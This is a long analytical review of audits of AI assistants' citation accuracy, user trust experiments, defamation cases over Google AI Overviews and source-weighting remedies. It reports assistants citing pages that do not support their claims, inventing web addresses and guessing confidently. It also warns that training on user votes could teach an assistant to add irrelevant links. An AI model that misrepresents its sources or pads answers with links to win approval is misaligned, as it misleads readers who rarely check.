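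One of their examples fits this explanation. The sentence they attribute to Claude Haiku, about dizziness and bruising after giving blood, matches the wording of the fitness company's blog it cites. Claude's low failure rate may therefore be weak evidence that its own sentences matched their sources.

The judge may also have been too strict with GPT-5. In another example, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited an archived page from the CDC, the US public health agency. The judge labelled this as fabricated. In support, the paper reports that a search of the page for "99.4%" and three other phrases found nothing. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

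1 − 921,000 ÷ 146,600,000 ≈ 99.4%

A reader can calculate the percentage from the page, as with George Harrison's age, so the citation should have passed. One case can't show how often the judge made this mistake, but it will affect models that calculate and summarise more than models that copy.

The difference in suitability is more reliable, because it depends only on which pages the models cited. It is still incomplete, because the software couldn't fetch many pages, including PDFs. GPT-5 linked to PDFs more than any other model (16.8% of its citations). Many were probably official documents or research papers, so GPT-5's true rate of unsuitable links may be lower than the measured 8.0%.

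A question about fish oil shows how little of this is visible to a user. When asked how much vitamin A is in one gram, all ten models concluded that ordinary fish-oil supplements contain hardly any, and that cod liver oil is a different matter. They gave 48 citations that the judge could check, and 29 failed on faithfulness:

| Company | Citations checked | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 0 |
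| OpenAI | 4 | 2 |
| xAI | 18 | 10 |
| Google | 7 | 6 |
| Perplexity | 13 | 11 |

The doubt about extracts applies to Anthropic's perfect score, but not to which pages the models cited. Claude cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs for the same conclusion.

### What the provider explains

According to the abstract, differences between providers explain 88–96% of the variance in citation quality. This variance is between the ten models' average scores, so the figure doesn't imply that a reader can tell from the provider whether a particular link is good.

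The published totals allow a rough calculation of how much it does help. The provider accounts for 152,431 units of variation in the faithfulness scores. The total variation is the number of citations times the square of the standard deviation, so the provider's share is

152,431 ÷ (761,495 × 1.73²) ≈ 7%

The same calculation gives about 4% for suitability. Good and bad links therefore vary far more within each company's answers than between companies.

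Seo and colleagues suspect that the provider effect comes mainly from the companies' search systems. That is plausible for suitability, since a model can only cite pages it receives. But a company's models also share training methods, and the audit used one method per company to extract the text to be tested. An experiment that gave every model the same search results would separate these causes.

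### Where the grid puts Wikipedia and the press

The suitability grid puts Wikipedia in the same column as Reddit and other forums:

| Subject of the page | Wikis and forums | News and magazines |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | 3 |
| Law | 1 | 3 |
| Finance | 2 | 3 |
| Education, science, engineering | 3 | 3 |
| Software and data | 5 | 3 |
| Work and society | 3 | 4 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 4 |
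| Everyday life, including entertainment | 4 | 4 |

A news article can never fail, whatever its subject or publisher. A Daily Mail article gets the same score as a Reuters article if it has a named author and a date. Wikipedia articles fail only on medicine, law and finance, where they fail automatically, even if they are accurate and have good footnotes.

The grid uses the page's subject, so it can miss the mismatch it was designed to find. Quillane's Wikipedia biography would count as entertainment and score 4, so the link would pass even if an assistant cited it for the claim that an asthma drug has no side effects. IMDb's page about the actor would also pass, whether the judge classed IMDb as a user-edited site or a company site, because company pages about everyday subjects score 3.

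The rate of unsuitable links was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for the rest. Part of that gap exists because the grid gives a failing score to more types of source in those three subjects. A hundred specialists rated the grid's cells and largely agreed with its scores, which supports the stricter standard. But they judged types of source, and nobody checked the quality of the individual pages.

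### From single links to whole answers

An answer with many links has many chances to contain a bad one. If each of *n* links fails with probability *f*, and the failures are independent, the share of answers with at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For Claude Sonnet, *f* is 0.131 and *n* averages 12.7, which gives 1 − 0.869^12.7, or about 83%. The observed share was 62.9%.

Part of the gap comes from using an average number of links, because extra links in an answer that already has a failure don't raise the number of answers with failures. Suppose half of the answers had 5 links and half had 20. At the same failure rate per link, 50% of the short answers and 94% of the long ones would contain a failure, or 72% overall.

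Failures can also cluster. Suppose every answer had 12.7 links and half the questions were easy, with 3% of links failing, while the other half were hard, with 23% failing. About 32% of the easy answers and 96% of the hard ones would contain a failure, or 64% overall. Clustering is likely in practice because some questions have few good pages and an answer can cite the same unhelpful page several times. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

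Counting a failure on any of the three scores gives still higher figures. According to the abstract, up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but the introduction and discussion give 90%. The results for individual models support the higher number, with 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. But this is a share of answers, not users, and one blog among nine links can be enough for an answer to be counted. An assistant that gave only one link per answer would score much better on this measure without choosing its sources any more carefully.

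### Two tests on the news

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news, in 14 languages. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy errors in about a fifth. Almost half had at least one significant problem.

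Using professional journalists avoids the weaknesses of an LLM judge. Similar problems also appeared across languages. But the journalists work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, which could have made them stricter. The 31% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 30.6% in CiteTrace, which is a share of links.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a different task, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University used in February 2025. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts and expressed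 doubt in only 15 responses.

Licensing deals did not guarantee correct citations. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, had a partnership with OpenAI. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, its partner. A republished copy may support a claim as well as the original does, so citing one would count as a failure to credit the publisher but not as a failure of faithfulness.

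The researchers picked excerpts that a Google search could trace within its first three results. That makes the tools' failures look worse and any comparison with Google unfair. People also rarely ask an assistant to trace a quotation. The 60% figure is good evidence that the tools guessed when they should have declined to answer, but it doesn't mean that 60% of links in ordinary answers were wrong.

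### Dead links

In the same test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 responses contained a link that led to an error page, as did more than half of Gemini's. Some of the addresses were invented, and Grok often made one up even after correctly identifying the article. In CiteTrace, about a year later, only 2.4% and 4.2% of the citations from the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast were unreachable. The improvement is large, though the tasks differ too much to measure it exactly.

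The other models in CiteTrace had rates of 2.1–5.0%, except Google's two, which had rates of 14.4% and 15.5%. Gemini supplied redirects that the software had to resolve before it could find the page, and some of these may have failed while the pages behind them still worked. The researchers' breakdown of failed downloads supports this, since they attributed only 2,009 of about 76,000 unreachable citations to domains that had expired or couldn't be found.

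Some citations fail because a real page is no longer available. GPT-5 cited the website of the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a US government report. The site would have been an excellent source, but it had gone offline in June 2025, and in the spring of 2026 readers could not open it at that address.

### Medical and scientific answers

In a 2025 Nature Communications paper, Kevin Wu and colleagues used SourceCheckup, an automated test, to check medical answers from seven models. The cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of the responses, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

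These rates can be reconciled. If each statement has an independent 30% chance of failing, about 76% of answers with four statements will contain at least one failure. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that a medical source must also be adequate for the patient and the decision, beyond supporting the statement. A page about adults might fully support a statement about a drug's dose, but a parent who relied on it could endanger a small child.

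*OpenBioRQ* (June 2026) put unsolved questions in biomedicine to AI agents built on GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Nearly all of the citations from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 led to real papers, while GLM-5.1 often invented identifiers, mostly for clinical trials. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper.

The 15.9% figure came from using a GLM model as the judge. With Claude Opus as the judge, it was 10.6%. The GLM judge marked more citations from Qwen and DeepSeek as wrong than Claude did, but fewer from GLM-5.1 (56.7%, against 64.9%). The GLM judge may be biased towards its own model family, although the GLM-5.1 percentages are based on only 97 real citations.

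### Deep research

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer research produces better citations. It put 303 questions to nine systems and reported the results as of August 27, 2025. Of the questions, 168 were about contested issues and were often slanted, such as one asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135.

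| System | Citations whose page supports the statement | Relevant statements that no listed page supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

GPT-5 was far better in deep research mode than with ordinary search. The other deep research systems did worse, and a long list of sources didn't help. You.com listed an average of 57 pages per answer, but about two-thirds of them weren't attached to any statement.

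Some of the figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's answers reportedly averaged about six citations, three or four of them sound, and about seven relevant statements. Yet 97.5% of relevant statements supposedly had no support from any listed page. Both can be true only if nearly all the sound citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in the results table.

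The judge, GPT-5, is another source of error, since its decisions about support had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 test cases. Venkit and colleagues also left out the roughly 15% of pages they couldn't read, so a statement could count as unsupported because the page supporting it was behind a paywall. The large gap between GPT-5's two modes is more believable than any single percentage, because the same judge assessed both.

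### Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test the summaries above Google's search results. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

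AI summaries were correct much more often than they were fully supported by their sources. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) covers the 1,609 Gemini 3 summaries that Oumi could check against their sources. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported, while 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. The sources supported 67% of the 4,876 individual claims.

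One summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but Jamaica's Daily Gleaner had reported the opening in May 1986. The summary's sources were weak: a Facebook post with no date, an imprecise travel blog, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Another summary had an adequate source but misread it. It linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but claimed there was no record of his induction.

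Google said the study had "serious holes". *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA contains errors, and that the benchmark's questions don't resemble real searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, called the last point "somewhat valid" but defended the need for outside tests.

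If about 3% of the answers in SimpleQA's answer key are wrong, as its creators estimated, up to a third of the 9% of summaries marked incorrect could be right. Most of the key also comes from Wikipedia, so the 91% accuracy figure partly measures agreement with Wikipedia. The 67% figure doesn't depend on the key, because Oumi got it by comparing claims with the linked text.

That figure also has weaknesses. Google's links usually point to a particular passage, and Oumi compared each claim only with the passages, page titles and addresses, so a claim supported further down the same page would count as unsupported. Oumi's researchers checked the judge by hand on only 25 accurate summaries, and the company uses the results to promote its own technology.

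The reported decline in support is even less certain. The newspaper wrote that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Those percentages are of all answers, right or wrong, to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare in both rounds. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. A change that large is unlikely to be chance, but the 158 questions are less than 4% of the full set, and they are the ones whose links happened to work with Oumi's software.

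### A stricter definition

In *Retrieved but Not Read* (October 2026), Walters, Chen and Toni reported much lower failure rates. They tested the models on 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. They counted a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicted the answer, and a person confirmed every such case. When every model was given the same search results, the rate of unfaithful citations ranged from 1.0% of graded answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Luna's rate with its own live search was 2.6%.

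Citations failed more often when the model hadn't opened the page. With live search, Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results 53.6% of the time. Across all the models in the controlled test, 6.4% of citations were unfaithful when the model hadn't opened any pages, compared with 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. This doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors, because models may open more pages for some questions than for others.

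In a further experiment by Walters and colleagues, Gemma 4 accepted an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself. It had not opened a page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the page in the prompt, it never accepted an outdated claim.

A faithful citation can also support an outdated answer. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna searched once, opened none of the results, and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier.

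### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Date | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Tested February 2025 | Wrong answer about where an excerpt came from | Over 60% of queries |
| SourceCheckup | Published 2025 | Medical answer without full support | 50–90% of answers, depending on the model |
| Venkit and colleagues | Results of August 2025 | Cited page doesn't support the statement | 21–69% of citations in the six systems above |
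| EBU | Published October 2025 | Serious sourcing problem | 31% of answers |
| Webb | Tested February 2026 | Claim lacks support in the linked passages | 33% of claims |
| Seo and colleagues | Tested March–April 2026 | Claim absent from the page or only loosely related to it | 30.6% of citations |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Published June 2026 | Real paper, but the wrong one | 10.6–15.9% of citations |
| Walters and colleagues | Published October 2026 | Page contradicts the answer | 1.0–9.4% of answers, depending on the model |

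The definition of failure alone can produce most of this range. In CiteTrace, the cited page contradicts the claim in 1.1% of citations, which is close to Luna's rate in the last row. The rate is 24.5% if failure means that the claim is missing from the page, and 38.8% if it means anything short of full support. If one unfaithful link makes a whole answer a failure, the rate reaches 91.8% for one of the Grok models. All four figures come from the same answers and the same judge.

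The failure rate also depends on the task. GPT-5's citations failed 21% of the time in Venkit and colleagues' deep research test, 42% in CiteTrace and 69% in Venkit and colleagues' test of ordinary search. There may be no page that supports the model's answer to a slanted question about energy policy, whereas the first line of a footballer's Wikipedia article usually names their club.

It is harder to tell whether citations are improving. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that links fully supported 51.5% of sentences. Oumi's 2026 figure was higher, at 67% of claims, but the two studies used different questions, assistants and judges. Companies also replace models faster than researchers can audit them. Google introduced Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, three months after Oumi's second test. Luna is more recent, but it is the lightest of three GPT-5.6 models. No published audit of citations appears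 to cover the most capable assistants available at the end of 2026.

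## Why do citations make an answer more believable than it deserves?

A bad citation does little harm if the reader opens the link and notices the problem, but most readers don't open it. Merely seeing a source can make a sentence more convincing to them, whatever the cited page contains.

The publisher's name can make an answer even more believable. Suppose a newspaper reports that Dora Quillane is thinking about retiring, and an assistant turns this into "Quillane has retired", with a link to the newspaper. Readers may trust that sentence as much as they trust the newspaper, although no reporter wrote it and no editor read it.

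How much an unopened link should raise a reader's confidence depends on how often the assistant attaches links to false statements. Suppose 80% of an assistant's statements are true, and it attaches links to 90% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones. The chance that a statement with a link is true is then

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45) ≈ 89%

If 80% of an assistant's answers are correct, and it attaches links to 90% of both its correct and incorrect answers, an answer with a link still has an 80% chance of being correct. The link is therefore no evidence that the answer is correct.

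Readers benefit from a book's references even if they never check them, because one person who does can expose an error for everyone. If each of 1,000 readers has a 1% chance of checking a reference, somebody almost certainly will. An AI answer may have only one reader, because the next person to ask the same question may get different wording and links. In that case, the chance that anyone checks the answer is only 1%.

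### Trust in random links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether links raise trust even when they are irrelevant to the answer. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people online, who each typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to three sentences.

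Each participant saw answers with no links, one link or five. The links appeared as numbers in square brackets, and hovering over a number showed the web address. Some participants got "valid" links, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

| Links per answer | Answers rated | Average trust (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
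| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

One link raised average trust by 0.37 points and five links raised it by 0.44, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that answers with valid links scored 0.39 points higher for trust than answers without links. Random links reduced that advantage by 0.27 points, to about 0.13. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust increased even when the links were random, but chance could easily produce a gap of 0.13 points between groups of this size.

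The gap between valid and random links is also hard to explain. Both looked the same until a participant rested the mouse on a number, which happened for only about a tenth of the answers with links. Each of those checks would have had to reduce trust by almost three points to lower the average by 0.27. But the answers whose random links people checked still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with links.

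A more likely explanation is that the people who got random links happened to give lower ratings. Each participant rated about ten answers, but the analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent. If a third of the variation came from lasting differences between people, the true margins of error would be twice the published ones. Even the effect of valid links would then be only just distinguishable from chance.

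Ding and colleagues also found that participants checked links in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%, and that more than half of the participants never checked any. They counted a check whenever a participant rested the mouse on a citation number, so these figures don't show whether anyone opened a page and read it.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. When the checked links were random, answers averaged 7.55, which was not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers without links. Seeing an irrelevant address may have removed the benefit of having a link. But Ding and colleagues had predicted that people would check answers they already doubted, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Checking a random link didn't make participants noticeably more suspicious of the chatbot's later answers.

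### A larger experiment

Li and Aral found a smaller effect in a much larger group in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions about public affairs, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers with links, and another saw the same text without them. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed.

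Li and Aral found that links raised the average rating by 0.09 points, or about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% for a single link in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The effect is probably real, because when Li and Aral repeatedly shuffled the group assignments in their data at random, a difference that large appeared only 3% of the time. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and those who had not worked in technology.

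Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Ratings fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. They conclude in their abstract that even incorrect or made-up links increase trust. That conclusion goes a little further than their test, because each altered answer had only one bad link, and participants who clicked on a different link, or on none, had no way to notice it.

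Li and Aral left two of the nine answers out of this comparison because Google's original links were already faulty. The answer about how governments fight inflation included tax cuts and higher public spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Adding the links still raised trust in that answer, and the topic was one of only three for which the increase was statistically significant.

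The links made participants spend about six seconds longer on each answer, mostly during the first few questions. But Li and Aral found no evidence that the extra time helped anyone notice the bad links.

### What users vote for

Users also seem to prefer answers with more links when they compare two side by side. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed assistants that could search the web, and voted for the answer they preferred.

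Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that one competitor beats another. With an added term for the number of links, it is

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + βx))

Here *s* is the difference in strength between the two assistants, and *x* is the difference in their number of links, rescaled to be comparable with other features. *β* measures how strongly *x* is associated with winning, and for links it was 0.209. If the two assistants were equally strong, a one-unit advantage in *x* would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

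To find out whether the links had to support the answer, a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations. It labelled each link as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it:

| Type of link | β | A's chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.29 | 57% |
| Irrelevant | 0.27 | 57% |
| Contradicting | Not statistically significant | – |

Users therefore favoured answers with irrelevant links about as much as answers with supporting ones. If a company trained an assistant on votes like these, the assistant could learn to add links whether or not they supported its claims.

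But the links may not have caused the preference. An answer with many irrelevant links may also cover more topics or give more useful advice, and users preferred longer answers too. "Irrelevant" also included inferences slightly different from what the page contained, so some of these links may have been useful.

The preference for more links seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that five links were no better than one. The results may differ because visitors to Search Arena could see that one answer had more links than the other, while each of Ding and colleagues' participants saw only one version.

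Search Arena's users also tended to prefer answers that linked to technology sites such as Stack Overflow (β = 0.073), community platforms such as Substack (0.061) and social media such as TikTok (0.057). They tended to vote against answers that linked to Wikipedia (−0.071). The language models' own ranking was nearly the reverse, with government sources first and social media near the bottom.

These effects are small. By the same formula, a one-unit increase in Wikipedia citations would lower an assistant's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. The effects also don't necessarily mean that users distrust Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. In one case, an answer about sports news that cited Wikipedia lost to one that cited a news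 outlet's sports pages and had more recent information.

### How often people click

The best evidence about everyday behaviour comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app record the pages they visited. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those results pages.

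People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared, in 8% of visits compared with 15%. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of those without. The summaries may have caused some of these differences, but Google also shows them more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", and many people asking those questions may have wanted only a short answer.

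The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Pew Research Center repeated the March searches in April because it hadn't recorded the original results pages, and it collected only the first three links from each summary. It would therefore have missed clicks on a fourth link or on one that had changed since March. Even if the true figure were 3%, 97% of visits would still have ended without a click on a cited source.

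People check sources more often when a researcher is watching. For *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), a study that preceded DeepTRACE, Venkit, Laban and colleagues watched 21 people, most of them researchers or doctoral students, use Google and one of three AI search tools: Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You.com. The participants thought aloud, and the researchers encouraged them to open links.

With the AI tools, participants hovered over about two sources per question and clicked on about one. With Google, they hovered over about 12 and clicked on about four. Part of this gap was unavoidable because the AI tools displayed only 4.3 sources on average. Google users also usually have to open a page to get a full answer, while people who have an AI answer open a source mainly to check the answer or learn more.

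Participants checked least when an answer was likely to please them. Venkit and colleagues first asked for their opinions on subjects such as whether zoos should exist, then gave them questions that assumed one side was right:

| Question | Sources the mouse rested on | Sources clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the participant's opinion | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Opposed the participant's opinion | 2.95 | 1.72 |

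The AI tools tended to give answers that supported whatever the question assumed, so someone who asked a question based on a claim they already believed could see little reason to open the links.

One participant said of citations, "I'll just see that there is a source", and admitted not checking it. Another was convinced by an answer's confident tone "without even looking at the source", but began to doubt the answer after opening the source. The study had only 21 participants, so it can't establish how common these reactions are.

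### Wolf River Electric

In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers told the company they had learned from Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The attorney general had taken action against several other solar companies, as Mealey's reported in *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025).

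Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025. The company says in its complaint that Google's AI Overview cited numerous sources for a false claim about it, and that none of them contained the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claim was false.

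Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. If the company's account is right, a customer who opened every link would have found no such lawsuit. But we don't know whether any customer noticed the links, or whether the same claim without links would have done less damage.

In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The judge did not rule on whether Google had defamed the company, and no court appears to have decided that since.

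In another case, James Keene, an author and television producer, alleges that a Google AI answer said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He says in his complaint that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. A judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene has not yet proved his allegations.

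Several companies sued Google in Munich over AI Overviews that falsely connected them with an alleged fraud scheme. As Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW, Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence because the overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable.

The judges also found that the overview was more than a list of other people's claims. It combined material from several pages into a structure that none of them had, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The ruling is not final. In June, Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling* that Google would appeal.

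### The case for keeping the links

Links also let readers find errors. All 21 participants in Venkit and colleagues' study found citations that did not support the answer, which they could do because the tools had linked to the pages. Keene could compare Google's claim with the Wikipedia article because Google had named the article. If an assistant gave Quillane's birth year without a source, a reader who doubted it would have to start a new search and could not tell where any mistake came from.

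Eighteen of the 21 participants in that study also objected to claims without citations, and many judged sources for themselves. One distrusted an answer to a scientific question because it relied on a LinkedIn post. The participants were experts, often asking about their own fields, so they were better placed than most readers to recognize a weak source.

An assistant that can't search may also give worse answers. Miroyan and colleagues compared a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search to assistants that had it. Users preferred the assistant with search in 126 comparisons and the one without in 90, and 99 were ties. The links could have influenced those votes, but when the researchers hid them in a separate test of Gemini with and without search, users still preferred the version with search for factual questions. This suggests that searching improved the text itself, although there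 was no clear difference overall. These votes measure preference rather than accuracy, but they are a reason to keep web search.

Some of the extra trust may be deserved, if an assistant's statements are more often true when they have links. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral measured whether links made people believe specific false statements. The clearest sign of misplaced trust is that people responded to broken or irrelevant links almost as they did to good ones. But that evidence comes from altering one link per answer and from votes that can't establish cause.

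### Trust outside the laboratory

The two experiments on trust also can't show how people use assistants over months, because participants spent only about 17 minutes on the task in Ding and colleagues' experiment and about 14 in Li and Aral's. Over months, people may learn to check an assistant after catching several mistakes, or stop checking after a hundred good answers. The participants had no stake in whether an answer was right, whereas a person choosing a solar company or a medicine has a reason to be careful.

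Trust ratings also don't show what people do with an answer. Li and Aral found that links made people slightly more willing to share an answer with a friend, but they didn't record whether anyone did. Pew Research Center's data cover what people did but not what they believed. Someone who ignored a link may have trusted the summary, dismissed it or already known the answer.

Both experiments also date from spring 2024, when fewer people were used to AI answers. A better test would randomly show or hide links in a real assistant and track what its users believe and do. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run such experiments, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results.

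## What reduces reliance on weak sources?

Readers rarely open the links, so the most useful remedies work before an answer reaches them. Developers can change which pages a model receives, train it to notice when pages disagree, or check its draft before readers see it. They can also put ratings beside the links. Several remedies have worked in tests, but most are much less effective when several pages repeat the same mistake.

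### Weighting pages by reliability

A search system can multiply each page's relevance by a weight for its type of source:

score = relevance × source weight

Search results can be reranked by multiplying each page's relevance by a weight for its source. A supplement seller's page with a relevance of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a hospital's page with a relevance of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, which scores 0.63. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this method on 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But their documents came with data that identified the weak sources, which may be harder to identify on the open web, where a seller can make an advertisement look like a medical journal.

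Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights from how often sources agree, so nobody has to check facts by hand:

1. The model answers a set of test questions (200 in their main experiments) separately from each source's pages. If a source has nothing relevant, the answer is "I don't know".
2. Every source gets one vote, and the most common answer to each question counts as correct.
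3. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
4. Each source gets a new weight, *N* × reliability − 1, where *N* is the number of sources.
5. The system repeats the vote with the new weights and rescores the sources until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until four have supplied an answer, then takes a weighted vote.

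One of their questions was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights were 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so its answer, which was correct, won the weighted vote.

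In a harder test, Hwang and colleagues used nine sources, some of which were right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%:

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Simple majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% correct | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

The method also needs little compute if it consults only a few sources. With 1,000 sources available, consulting all of them took about 627,000 tokens per question, while stopping at four took about 5,400 and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Hwang and colleagues say the method is harder to use on specialised topics, where few other sources cover the same facts.

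The weighted vote can still work when seven of nine sources are bad because each bad source gave a wrong answer chosen at random from nine possibilities, so the bad sources seldom agreed with one another. The good sources agreed because their pages all gave the correct answer.

### When bad sources copy each other

Now suppose the seven bad sources all copy one unreliable website, and all nine sources answer every test question. The copies win every vote, so each gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 9 × 1 − 1 = 8. The two good sources match the winning answer only about 10% of the time, so each gets a weight of about −0.1, and their votes count slightly against their own answers.

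Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, took 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet in the sample. They then showed four models false claims about invented people and counted how many each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints and a note that they share one source |
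|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation despite the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected, rejecting true claims as well and accepting fewer claims than it did from a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the sources. A false label could also mislead a model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changes how much weight models give a message, even when nothing confirms the source is genuine.

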